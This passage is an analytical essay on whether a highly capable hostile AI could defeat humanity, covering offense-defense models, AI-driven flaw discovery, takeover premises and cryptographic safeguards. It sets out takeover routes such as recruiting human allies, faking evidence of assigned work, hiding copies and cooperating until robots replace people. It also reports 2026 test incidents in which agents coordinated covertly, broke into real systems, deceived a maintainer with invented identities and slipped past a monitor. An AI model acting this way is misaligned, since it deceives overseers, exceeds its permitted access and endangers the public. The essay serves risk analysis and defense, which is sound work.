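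Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish between technology that increases the quantity each side brings to a conflict, technology that changes the contest success function, and technology that creates a new form of conflict. Their scaling result applies to the first kind. A vastly more capable AI might do all three.

### An illustration with ten flaws

A simplified version of the software model shows how much depends on whether the defender keeps up. The numbers are an illustration and do not describe any real system. Suppose that a system has ten flaws, that the attacker finds each one with chance a, and that the defender independently finds and fixes each one with chance d. The attacker can use a particular flaw if it finds the flaw and the defender does not, which has a chance of a(1 − d). The chance that the attacker has at least one opening is then:

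1 − (1 − a(1 − d))¹⁰

| Attacker's chance of finding each flaw (a) | Defender's chance of finding and fixing it (d) | Chance of at least one opening |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 94% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 65% |

In the first three rows, matched sides improve together, and the attacker's chance rises before it falls. In the last row, the defender is still very good, but the attacker's chance is slightly higher than when both sides were poor. If the defender stays at 0.9 while the attacker improves from 0.1 to 1, the attacker's chance rises from about 10% to 65%. The reassuring fall in the attacker's chance at high capability assumes that the sides are matched, which a large capability gap would rule out.

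Ten flaws is also a small number. If there are 100 flaws and each side has a 0.99 chance of finding any given one, the attacker has a 63% chance of an opening, and d must rise to about 0.999 to bring that below 10%. A more capable attacker might also recognise kinds of flaw that the defender has not thought to look for, and d is zero for those.

On the other hand, a single opening is often not enough. An attacker with a 65% chance of getting through each of five independent layers of defence gets through all five 12% of the time. Layers are less useful against a stronger attacker. With a 95% chance at each layer, it gets through all five 77% of the time. If the layers share software, one flaw might also open several at once.

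### Does the balance change much in practice?

The models allow for large shifts in the balance between attack and defence, but Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, finds little evidence of such shifts in history. The cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor become overwhelming, and no major country has gained a decisive advantage from them. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by six orders of magnitude without a noticeable increase in biological attacks. Deaths in war, as a share of world population, varied widely from year to year between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend. Tabarrok concludes that anyone who expects AI to be different needs strong evidence.

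His tentative explanation is that every attacker is also a defender. Invaders have to hold what they conquer, and hackers have to protect their own computers, so a technology that favours attack gives nobody a clear gain. In a follow-up, *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance*, he adds that defenders spend more when they have more to lose. If $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the carrier's owner would pay for any countermeasure that cost less than the carrier.

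Several readers objected to the evidence. Ben Stewart replied that many things besides the balance between attack and defence affect the number of deaths in war, and that technology has clearly shifted the balance at times. Castles helped defenders until cannon could break them, and machine guns and barbed wire helped defenders in the First World War. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, a longer reply, notes that wars may last longer and kill more people when defence is strong, and suggests looking at territory instead of deaths. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land, far more than the four largest political units of the distant past could have held.

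Other replies question whether the past is a good guide to AI. The writer gwern pointed out that a few nuclear powers could have built bombs capable of making much of the Earth uninhabitable, but had no practical use for them. The fact that no such disaster has happened is therefore weak evidence that it is impossible. Another reader, finm, suggested that speed alone could help attackers if defence includes a step that takes a fixed time, such as waiting for a human to respond. A delay that is harmless when attacks take months might be fatal when they take minutes.

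The most important objection for a conflict with AI is that a temporary advantage may be enough. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* points out that it is little comfort to a conquered people that their conqueror will one day have to defend itself. States usually learn one another's technologies soon, whereas an AI might keep its inventions secret or build weapons that people could not operate. It might also have no need to defend against its own weapons. For example, an AI that did not need human labour might poison the air without doing itself much harm.

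Tabarrok's evidence is a good reason to doubt that each new technology will let small groups defeat large ones, if the large groups can copy it. The evidence is much less relevant to an opponent that is far ahead of everyone else and does not share human weaknesses.

Bressler and colleagues challenge a different assumption, that the world always gets worse as attack gets easier. In their model, two equal states decide how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. The states are best off when defence has a large advantage, because a small army is then enough to keep the peace. As attack becomes easier, they must spend more on deterrence, and at some point war breaks out anyway. They are worst off around that point, because neither attack nor defence has much of an advantage, so extra arms matter most and wars are long and costly. If attack becomes easier still, wars are quick, states spend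 less on arms, and the winner has no rival left to arm against.

Their historical examples include the Warring States period in China, which ended after more than two centuries when the state of Qin, with better siege technology and organisation, conquered the others in nine years. James Fearon also doubts the conventional view that war is more frequent when attack is easy. His *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) argues that changes in military technology and organisation since 1648 suggest the opposite. One of his reasons, according to Garfinkel and Dafoe, is that easy attack may make the results of war more variable, which could deter cautious leaders.

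The finding that a moderate attack advantage is worst gives humans little reason to welcome a very large one. In the model, a quick war is an improvement because either of two equal states might win it, though the loser gets nothing from then on. People facing a far more capable AI would not have an even chance of winning, so they would benefit mainly when attack is hard and deterrence takes few resources.

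### Finding flaws and fixing them

Computer security researchers have long disagreed about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, although more seem to think attackers do. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments for each side. Attackers need only one success and can choose the target and the time, while defenders have to keep their systems running. But defenders decide how to build their networks, can watch what happens inside them, and can recover from an attack. Lohn considered how AI might affect each argument and found no single answer to whether it will help attack or defence overall.

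Greater AI capability could favour attackers by easing their shortage of experts. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a RAND paper, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that cyberattacks have rarely had broad and lasting effects on a country because attackers struggle to predict what their operations will do, must work within complex secrecy rules, and cannot assemble enough experts. Of these constraints, Sulmeyer expects AI agents to ease the shortage of experts most. A rogue AI able to run many copies of itself might hardly face that shortage, and secrecy rules would not apply to it. It might still struggle to predict how a complex network would respond.

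Finding software flaws became much easier in 2026. In early April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview so that they could search their own software. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that these organisations had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by the start of June, and that Anthropic was inviting about 150 more to join. Anthropic also used the model to scan open-source software. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this scan found an estimated 23,019 flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical.

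Software companies are also releasing more fixes. Microsoft's monthly update for July 2026 covered 622 flaws, three times the previous record of 206, set the month before (CyberScoop, 2026). In November, the security expert Bruce Schneier repeated an estimate that 3% of all the critical flaws ever recorded had come to light in the past month. This is weak evidence, because the figure in *AI Vulnerability Finding* (Schneier, 2026) comes from a social media post and is given without supporting data.

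Fixing flaws has been much slower than finding them. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of fixes for only 97, about 6%, according to a company dashboard quoted by Openwall (2026). Anthropic says the bottleneck is the number of people available to check reports and write and distribute fixes. In the ten-flaw illustration, a defender who finds 99% of the flaws but fixes only 6% of those has a d of about 0.06. An attacker who also finds 99% is almost certain to find at least one that hasn't been fixed.

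The 6% figure probably makes the defenders look worse than they are, because many of the reports were only weeks old. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) suspected that something was wrong with the data and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Later figures might have settled the matter, but in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) found in July that Anthropic had not updated its list of reported flaws since publishing it in May.

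Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws and tracks which ones attackers use. He identified 1,061 publicly recorded flaws that people had found with the help of AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, roughly the same rate as for all flaws. In the first half of 2026, 45% more flaws were published than in the previous six months, but the number newly known to be in use by attackers rose by only 10%. Attackers began using about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, almost the same as in 2024 and 2025. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) presents these results as a corrective to predictions of a "vulnpocalypse". Garrity concludes that, for now, access to the best models probably helps defenders more than attackers.

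However, Garrity also reports that the median time between the publication of a flaw and the first known attack using it fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Many attacks are discovered only months or years later, so the low rate for recent flaws may rise. The data cover only attacks that somebody noticed, and a much more capable attacker would presumably be harder to notice.

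Attackers also appear to have begun using AI. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first case the company had seen of an attacker with a zero-day exploit that Google believed AI had developed. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks it may have found the flaw in time to prevent that. By the end of September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reported that AI was measurably changing the pace of both vulnerability discovery and attacks.

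Faster discovery also threatens the usual way of handling flaws. Anthropic explains that researchers conventionally keep a new flaw secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a fix becomes available, so that users have time to update. This works only if attackers do not find the flaw in the meantime. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw from only a rough idea of it, before the public fix came out. If a rumour is enough, even the discussion needed to organise a fix can help attackers. The waiting period is the fixed delay that finm described, and faster AI on both sides makes it more dangerous for defenders unless they also let AI write, test and install the fixes.

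Project Glasswing shows how humans might compensate for such delays by letting defenders use a new model before attackers can get anything as good. This works less well if the attacker is itself an AI. A rogue AI might be newer than any system the defenders had used, and so could find flaws their searches had missed. Or it might be the model they had used to search, in which case it might not have reported everything it found.

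## What would an AI need in order to defeat humanity?

Getting into computers is a long way from defeating a civilisation. The argument that humans would lose to a hostile and highly capable AI needs roughly five premises:

1. The AI gains money and computers without people noticing in time.
2. It makes enough copies of itself to rival a large human workforce.
3. It acts faster than people can respond.
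4. It gets the means to act in the physical world, through machines or through people who work for it.
5. It can eventually do without human labour.

An AI would not need the fifth premise if it wanted to rule people or did not care about its own survival. The premises also support one another, because an AI that had money, computers or copies of itself could more easily get the other two. It could buy computers with money, run copies on them, and use the copies to earn more money.

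### How many copies could run?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks an AI would not have to be superintelligent to win. His argument in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. Whoever trains the first AI that can do any job a person can do remotely will therefore have enough computers to run a great many copies. Karnofsky assumes that the training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that one copy, working at human speed, needs 10¹⁴ a second:

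10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or about 300 million years

The computing power used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. If the training took a year, the same machines could run all 300 million at once. If it took three months, they could run about 1.2 billion. Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money, rent more computers and find cheaper ways to run, which would increase their numbers.

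He compares them to a population of skilled people on another planet, roughly as many as there are humans, who are trying to bring down civilisation over the Internet. That would be alarming even if none of them were geniuses.

The estimate depends on the ratio between two very uncertain numbers. If each copy needed 100 times as much computing power, perhaps because hard problems took long chains of reasoning, there would be three million copies instead of 300 million. That would still be more than the number of people in the US armed forces.

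A bigger doubt is whether the copies would all be on the same side. To act together, they would need to communicate and trust one another. Cold Takes suggests they could open email accounts, but human overseers could read the emails, or pose as an AI and ask about the plan. Copies of one model might need little discussion because they would reason alike. For the same reason, overseers could study a copy in their custody to learn what the others were likely to do.

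### Money and machines that nobody notices

Karnofsky describes two ways for AIs to get computers that people would not shut down. They could use deception, threats or genuine promises to recruit human allies, who would rent servers and buy property in their own names. Or they could stay on a company's servers and fake evidence that they were doing their assigned work. Once they had a base of their own, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries, especially if nobody was sure how dangerous it was.

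A larger population of AIs is harder to hide. A few copies could run on rented or stolen machines without attracting attention, but hundreds of millions would need large data centres, which use a lot of electricity and whose owners expect payment. Karnofsky answers that people will probably build the large population themselves, because it is profitable, and that the AIs will mostly behave until they can act together. In that case, everyone would know where the computers were but would be wrong about what the AIs intended.

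Some AIs might attack before they were likely to win. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an AI which expects its developers to replace it could rationally gamble on a small chance of success, and that others might attack early out of overconfidence. Failed attempts would warn people about the danger. Karnofsky doubts the warning would be enough, because people in revolutions and civil wars often go quickly from peace to fighting once they see a chance to win.

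### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, several models broke into real systems during tests, and the testers' published accounts give some evidence about hiding, coordination and money. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's agents came to cooperate without permission before the attack on Hugging Face. From May, they used a shared software store as a message board. Some OpenAI staff saw this in late May, but the people who dealt with an outage in early July did not know about the board or understand what it meant. They rebuilt the store, which wiped the board, but the agents had a new one the same day.

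The agents then divided up the work, shared stolen credentials and broke into Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July, after a security alert.

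The agents were trying to pass a test, although all this resembles the early steps of a takeover. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Many agents already had the answer they needed but kept attacking because they misunderstood how OpenAI would grade it, so the break-in did not improve their scores. No one planned the agents' coordination. They hindered one another and did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on, so people might have been able to disrupt the coordination by posting their own messages.

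Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, and the company later found a fourth incident. According to the instructions, the models had no Internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

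In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library, and 15 real systems installed it. The model needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address. Although it could break into a security company, it tried several ways to find money for a phone number and failed. It then found a free email service that did not require one.

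Anthropic first called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that their reasoning was biased towards that belief. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the Internet was real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the task and no attempt at concealment. But one type of monitor it tested would have missed the incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the systems as simulated.

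AI agents used deception on real people in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately given them Internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 runs. One agent invented several online identities to pressure a software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped every run within about an hour of the alert, though the behaviour had begun three days earlier. It found no resulting real-world harm, but thought that only human vigilance had prevented harm in several cases.

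These accounts are good evidence that models can enter poorly defended systems, cooperate and deceive people without being told to, and go unnoticed for days or weeks. They are not evidence that a model wanted power for its own sake or could survive a determined shutdown. In the tests, the models were asked to hack, and most of the usual safeguards were off. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. AI would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown, among other things.

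### Acting faster than people

MIRI notes that AI systems already write text and code orders of magnitude faster than people, and expects them to stay faster as their abilities broaden. An AI might also be able to run fewer copies of itself at a higher speed. If the computers that ran 300 million copies at human speed could instead run three million copies 100 times faster, each copy would do about two years of thinking in a week.

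But fast thinking does not speed up everything else. Suppose a new machine takes a year to design and another year to build and test. If the AI thinks 100 times faster, the design takes less than four days, but the whole project still takes just over a year. Better thinking might reduce the number of tests needed, though there are limits to what anyone can predict without them.

Speed matters more when most of the steps happen inside computers and the other side has to wait for people. AISI's staff took only an hour to act, but an AI that thought 100 times faster would have had about four days' worth of thinking in that time.

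### Getting hands

An AI without a body could hire or deceive people, operate robots remotely, or take over equipment that already depends on software. Karnofsky expects companies and armies to put AIs in charge of many vehicles, robots and weapons anyway, in which case the AIs would only have to stop obeying. People are already connecting AIs to physical equipment. Anthropic, for example, has opened a preview of a shared specification for AI agents to operate physical devices safely, starting with research laboratories and advanced manufacturers.

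The best safeguard is probably to keep dangerous equipment separate. Armed forces can keep weapons off shared networks, require a person to authorise their use, and buy from suppliers whose systems do not have the same faults. These measures would slow an AI down a great deal, but they only work if armed forces accept slower weapons than those of less cautious rivals.

Human helpers are also risky for the AI. If one person in 1,000 agreed to help and one in 100 reported the approach, the AI would be reported about ten times for every person it recruited. It could reduce the risk by choosing people carefully, or by splitting the work into harmless-looking jobs so that nobody knew what they were helping with. Ordinary businesses already work this way to some extent, since few of the people who make a component know where it will end up.

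### Could an AI do without human labour?

An AI that killed or drove away its human workers would have to keep its own computers running. It would need electricity, cooling, spare parts and eventually new chips, and people now do much of the work of supplying these.

The AI's first problem would be electricity. Gas and coal plants need regular fuel deliveries, and grid operators have to balance supply and demand from moment to moment. If most customers suddenly stopped using power, parts of the grid could fail. A data centre with its own solar panels and batteries would be much safer, because it would need no fuel and could disconnect from the grid. An AI that planned ahead could prefer such sites, and companies might build them for commercial reasons.

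Computers also break down often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. It attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. But software can only work around a broken chip, and someone still has to replace it. If a tenth of an AI's working chips failed permanently each year and nobody replaced them, half would be gone after about six and a half years. At that rate, the AI would have years to find a substitute for human technicians, as long as the power and cooling lasted.

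Replacing the chips would be much harder than keeping them running. Most of the world's advanced chips come from a few factories, mainly in Taiwan. Those factories rely on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, which has many specialised suppliers. The factories are highly automated, but they need technicians, very pure chemicals and a constant supply of parts. An AI could stockpile chips or use older designs that are easier to make. A vastly more capable one might invent a simpler process, but it would still have to build and test the equipment.

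Robots would have to do the physical work. They are already good at factory jobs where the same parts always arrive in the same positions. Maintenance is less regular, because a technician may have to find an unfamiliar fault, reach into an awkward space and improvise a repair. Robots also wear out. If each one lasted five years, the robot workforce would have to replace a fifth of itself every year to stay the same size, while also running the mines, power plants and chip factories. No country comes close to running that whole chain without people.

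This dependence gives humans leverage for now, and it may be the best objection to the argument that an AI could defeat humanity quickly. It is less reassuring in the long run, because companies want robots that can do all these jobs. An AI that understood its position would have good reason to cooperate until people had built enough robots to replace them. It could also force or pay some people to keep working. The greater near-term danger may be an AI that attacks before it can survive alone, because it misjudges how much it needs people or does not care.

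### Losing without knowing how

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think it is a mistake to make the argument that an AI could defeat humanity depend on any particular plan. In "We'd Lose", a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare the situation to chess. Someone playing against a top chess program can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat them, since anyone who could predict those moves would play as well as the program. The chapter's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*, calls trying to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AIs "a dicey affair".

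This argument is strong against anyone who feels safe because they can block every attack they have thought of, but it does not establish how large an advantage the AI needs. The chess player is sure to lose because the two sides start with equal armies, and the chess engine Leela lost to a grandmaster when it gave up its queen for a knight. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* objects that people imagine a superintelligence as the hero of a television series, who can escape any trap by being clever. Its author would not worry even about a machine 100 times smarter than a human in every field.

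This objection seems too relaxed, since a real AI would probably not start in a hopeless position. But it does identify the defences worth trusting, which rely on something every plan needs, such as electricity. They do not require people to guess what the AI will do, whereas a defence against one imagined plan may be useless if the AI thinks of another.

### Would better defences prevent a quick victory?

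*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, has an ending in which humans lose. An AI called Consensus-1 spreads factories and solar panels across the land for about three months, then kills almost everyone with engineered diseases and uses drones against the survivors. It no longer needs people because it already has a robot economy.

Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks the AI 2027 scenario treats AI and humans unequally. In *My response to AI 2027*, he points out that the AI gains extraordinary powers in the scenario while human defences stay much as they are, even though it has cancer and ageing cured by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings.

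Buterin suggests that cleaner air might cut disease transmission by a factor of 4, rapid detection of infections by 3, and stronger immune defences by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A disease that would otherwise pass from each patient to 15 other people would pass to fewer than one on average, and outbreaks would die out. This calculation assumes that nearly everyone has the protections and that the attacker cannot design around them. He accepts that a biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous.

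He is also more optimistic than most experts about computer security. If only an attacker had a superhuman tool for finding flaws, they would find many, but if everyone had such tools, developers could remove the flaws before releasing their software. To protect people against manipulation, he wants them to have their own AIs that check what they read and hear. If time is short, he would start with politicians, officials and the programmers who make important decisions.

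These defences can work only if Consensus-1 does not control all the local authorities that provide physical security, cannot hack all the defences at once, and does not control information so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves. Even then, Buterin does not promise that humans would win, but he argues that a high chance of an attack at least partly failing could deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose.

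Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that a rival friendly AI could counter any particular attack, and that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in the AI 2027 scenario. But the scenario has no such AI. The first superintelligences have the wrong goals, their company and the US government trust them, and they use their lead to stop rivals from appearing. People would have to ask these AIs to build the defences. The AIs could work visibly on many defensive projects and neglect the few that would stop them.

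Tom Davidson thought people might detect this. A company could ask human experts for the 50 most promising defensive projects, ask its AI separately, and treat a good idea missing from the AI's list as a warning sign. Kokotajlo replied that people would not agree on what the omission meant. He compared the AIs to OpenAI, which does not do everything outside experts would recommend to prevent a concentration of power, yet people do not agree that this proves bad intentions.

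Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about how large a lead is dangerous. Kokotajlo feared that friendly AIs six months behind the leader would lose, and said he would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of it. He also expected making an AI safe to set a company back by more than three months. Davidson answered that new factories and other infrastructure take years to build, so a six-month lead might not matter much.

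Buterin's defences make a quick and complete victory look doubtful if somebody other than the hostile AI builds and controls them. But he says defence is unrealistic when one side gets very far ahead and nobody else keeps up.

### Humans with weaker but loyal AIs

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) gives a reason to think that loyal AIs could be enough. He proposes that for any strategy a hostile AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could use an analogous one. Suppose humans hold 99% of the world's resources and the hostile AI holds 1%. The humans could split into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI, and each group could copy its strategy. They should then end up with about 99% of the influence, and they could do better by cooperating to shut the AI down.

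The assumption requires humans to have AIs that are both loyal and about as capable as the hostile one. If their AIs are weaker, the outcome depends on how much weaker. The contest success function given earlier, with r set to 1, illustrates this. A hostile AI with 1% of the resources wins 91% of the time if its resources are 1,000 times as effective as the humans', but only 9% if loyal AIs reduce that advantage to a factor of 10. On these invented numbers, humans have at least even odds if their loyal AIs, even though weaker than the hostile one, reduce its advantage to a factor of about 100 or less.

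Comparing resources leaves out surprise. Suppose a hidden group with 1% of the resources can destroy everyone else in one attack. The other 99 groups of the same size could do this too, but that only protects them if they strike first, and they may not know they have an enemy.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist, raised a different objection in the discussion of Christiano's proposal. He argued that loyal AIs that defer to human judgement will sometimes lose to AIs that do not, because people make mistakes and may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to approve it. Christiano replied that people need not approve each plan in detail. They could ask their AIs to gather resources useful for many purposes and keep those resources under human control. He was more worried that people would hand their resources to an untrustworthy AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

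Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, argued in a 2022 essay on defending the world against out-of-control AIs that defenders cannot copy some of a hostile AI's strategies. It is often easier to destroy than to protect, and people need air, food and a functioning society, while a hostile AI might not. People would also keep their own AIs within laws and social norms. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* agrees that legal limits put defenders at a basic disadvantage, and adds that a hostile AI may need to win in only one field. It recommends many overlapping layers of defence, but concludes that AI could still threaten human existence even if researchers solved alignment.

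Governments relax their rules in wartime, so legal limits would probably matter most before people realised they were at war. The other differences would remain. If a hostile AI can survive in conditions that would kill people, humans cannot threaten it with the same weapons, and the AIs on the human side would have to protect billions of people as well as fight.

Whether a single rogue AI could win therefore depends heavily on which other AIs are running. In an exercise in Washington based on *AI 2027*, the players responded to an obvious warning by shutting down AI servers around the world. This took several months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players had also switched off every AI that might have helped against it, and they largely agreed that they had lost. The exercise is weak evidence about what would really happen, because the players had to imagine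 what the hidden AI could do. But it shows that a global shutdown would be a difficult choice, because it would take computers away from the defenders as well as the attacker.

Running many AIs is safer only if some of them are loyal. Lukas Finnveden, in the discussion of Kokotajlo's reply, expected several hostile superintelligences to join forces against humanity and divide the gains. Another reader thought one of them might prefer to side with humans for, say, 80% of all future resources, instead of sharing equally with two other AIs. A third objected that people could not check or enforce such a deal, so the AI would betray them once they were no longer useful. People could probably hold the AI to a deal while it still needed their power stations and chip factories, but only if they had not already promised to hand those over.

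## What can no intelligence do, however great?

If people cannot guess what a more capable AI will do, they need defences that work whatever it does. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, which RAND published in 2025, Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesise that such defences are feasible. They propose basing them on limits that no attacker can escape. These limits come from computational complexity (how many steps a calculation takes), information theory (how much anyone can learn from a given message), and the difficulty of changing things in the physical world.

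They do not expect any defence to be perfect, but they think a safeguard is worth having if it uses up the attacker's time, computing power or energy and gives people a better chance of noticing the attack. They also want researchers to state exactly what the AI can do, as security engineers do with human attackers. People debating superintelligence often skip this step, even though no safeguard can pass a test against an opponent who can do anything.

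### Alice, Bob and AIvan

In Vermeer and Heitzenrater's example, Alice wants to send Bob a message, and an AI called AIvan wants to read it. At first, AIvan can only search computers for stored keys, so Alice and Bob keep their keys offline. Electronic devices also leak faint signals, so they put their equipment inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. In case AIvan has a quantum computer, they switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist one. Finally, in case AIvan has discovered new physics, they use a one-time pad, which is a random key as long as the message. They use the key once and then destroy it.

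All the defences before the one-time pad have known weak points. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges on a network with no Internet connection; someone probably carried it in on a USB drive. A Faraday cage does not stop a person from walking out with the key. Post-quantum cryptography relies on problems nobody knows how to solve quickly, but AIvan may be better at mathematics than everyone who has tried. The secrecy of the one-time pad, by contrast, does not depend on how well AIvan can calculate.

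### A message that no computer can read

Suppose Alice's message is STAY. She numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25 and adds a random key, XBQJ, going back to A after Z. S (18) plus X (23) makes 41, and subtracting 26 leaves 15, so the first letter becomes P. The whole message becomes PUQH. Bob has the same key and subtracts it to recover STAY.

AIvan intercepts PUQH and tries all 456,976 possible four-letter keys. Each gives a different message, and together they give every four-letter combination exactly once:

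| Key | What PUQH would mean |
|---|---|
| XBQJ | STAY |
| DGVD | MOVE |
| KJMD | FLEE |
| IMND | HIDE |

Alice chose the key at random, so every key is equally likely, and AIvan has no reason to prefer one message to another. If it already thought there was a 70% chance that the message was STAY, it should still think so. Bayes' rule shows why:

P(message | PUQH) = P(PUQH | message) × P(message) / P(PUQH)

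A random four-letter key has a 1 in 456,976 chance of turning any given four-letter message into PUQH. Because the chance is the same for every message, intercepting PUQH does not make any of them more likely to be the one sent. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in the 1940s that this holds for messages of any length if the key is as long as the message. A more powerful computer would not help, because the intercepted letters contain no information about the message except its length.

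The proof applies only if the key is random, secret and never reused. If Alice uses XBQJ twice, AIvan can subtract one intercepted message from the other. This removes the key and leaves the difference between the two original messages, which is often enough to work out both if they are long. In the 1940s, Soviet officials issued some pages of their pads twice, and American codebreakers read parts of about 3,000 messages.

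A one-time pad also doesn't stop AIvan from seeing who is writing to whom, and when, or from blocking the message. If it correctly guesses that the message is STAY, it can replace PUQH with JPLN, which Bob will read as MOVE. Alice and Bob can guard against this by using a second secret key to check whether anyone has changed the message. The best checks of this kind work even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, apart from a tiny chance of a lucky guess.

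However, AIvan would probably get around the encryption by copying the pad before Alice used it, reading the message on Bob's screen, or persuading Bob to reveal it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater call people "side channels", meaning ways around a security protocol. They argue that persuasion might fail or expose the AI, and that systems can require several people to act together. Extra people, like extra layers of software defence, help less against a stronger attacker, and they would hardly help if one argument worked on everyone.

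Engineers can also split a key so that any three of five people can reconstruct it, while any two learn nothing about it from their shares. As with the pad, extra computing power does not help the two. This is a good defence against one or two corrupt or gullible people, but not against an AI that can persuade almost anyone.

There is little evidence about how persuasive such an AI would be. In a series of role-plays, Yudkowsky acted as a confined AI and talked some, but not all, of his gatekeepers into releasing him. These few games are weak evidence of what a system far better at persuasion than any human could do.

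### Ciphers that are only hard to break

One-time pads are impractical for most of the Internet, because every shop would need to exchange random data with each customer in advance. Ordinary encryption uses short keys that strangers can agree on online. In RSA, one of the most common systems, part of the public key is a large number made by multiplying two secret prime numbers. Anyone who finds the primes can read the messages. The public number, unlike PUQH, contains all the information an attacker needs, so only the difficulty of finding the primes protects the user.

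Researchers measure this difficulty by trying to factor a published set of challenge numbers. According to an entry in an online catalogue of primes, *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (Gudipati, 2026), Eric Lu factored the 862-bit number RSA-260 on 3 September 2026, breaking a record that had stood since February 2020. Stephen Weis of Anthropic reports in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) that he factored an 896-bit number sixteen days later. Both had help from AI coding agents. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes how Weis used Claude and idle graphics processors.

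These records came from running a known method more efficiently. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks such attempts, describes them as "faster engineering, not a math break". The number of steps the method needs to factor a number N grows roughly as:

exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, the 896-bit number was only about seven times harder to factor than the 829-bit record from 2020. The 2,048-bit numbers now in common use are about 35 billion times harder than the 896-bit one. Even if factoring became ten times easier every year, it would take more than ten years for them to become as easy to factor as the 896-bit number was.

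But nobody has proved that this is the best possible method, and a much better one could make the 35 billion irrelevant. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods on which Internet security depends. These weaknesses are as old as the methods themselves. The companies did not name the affected systems or publish their methods, and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

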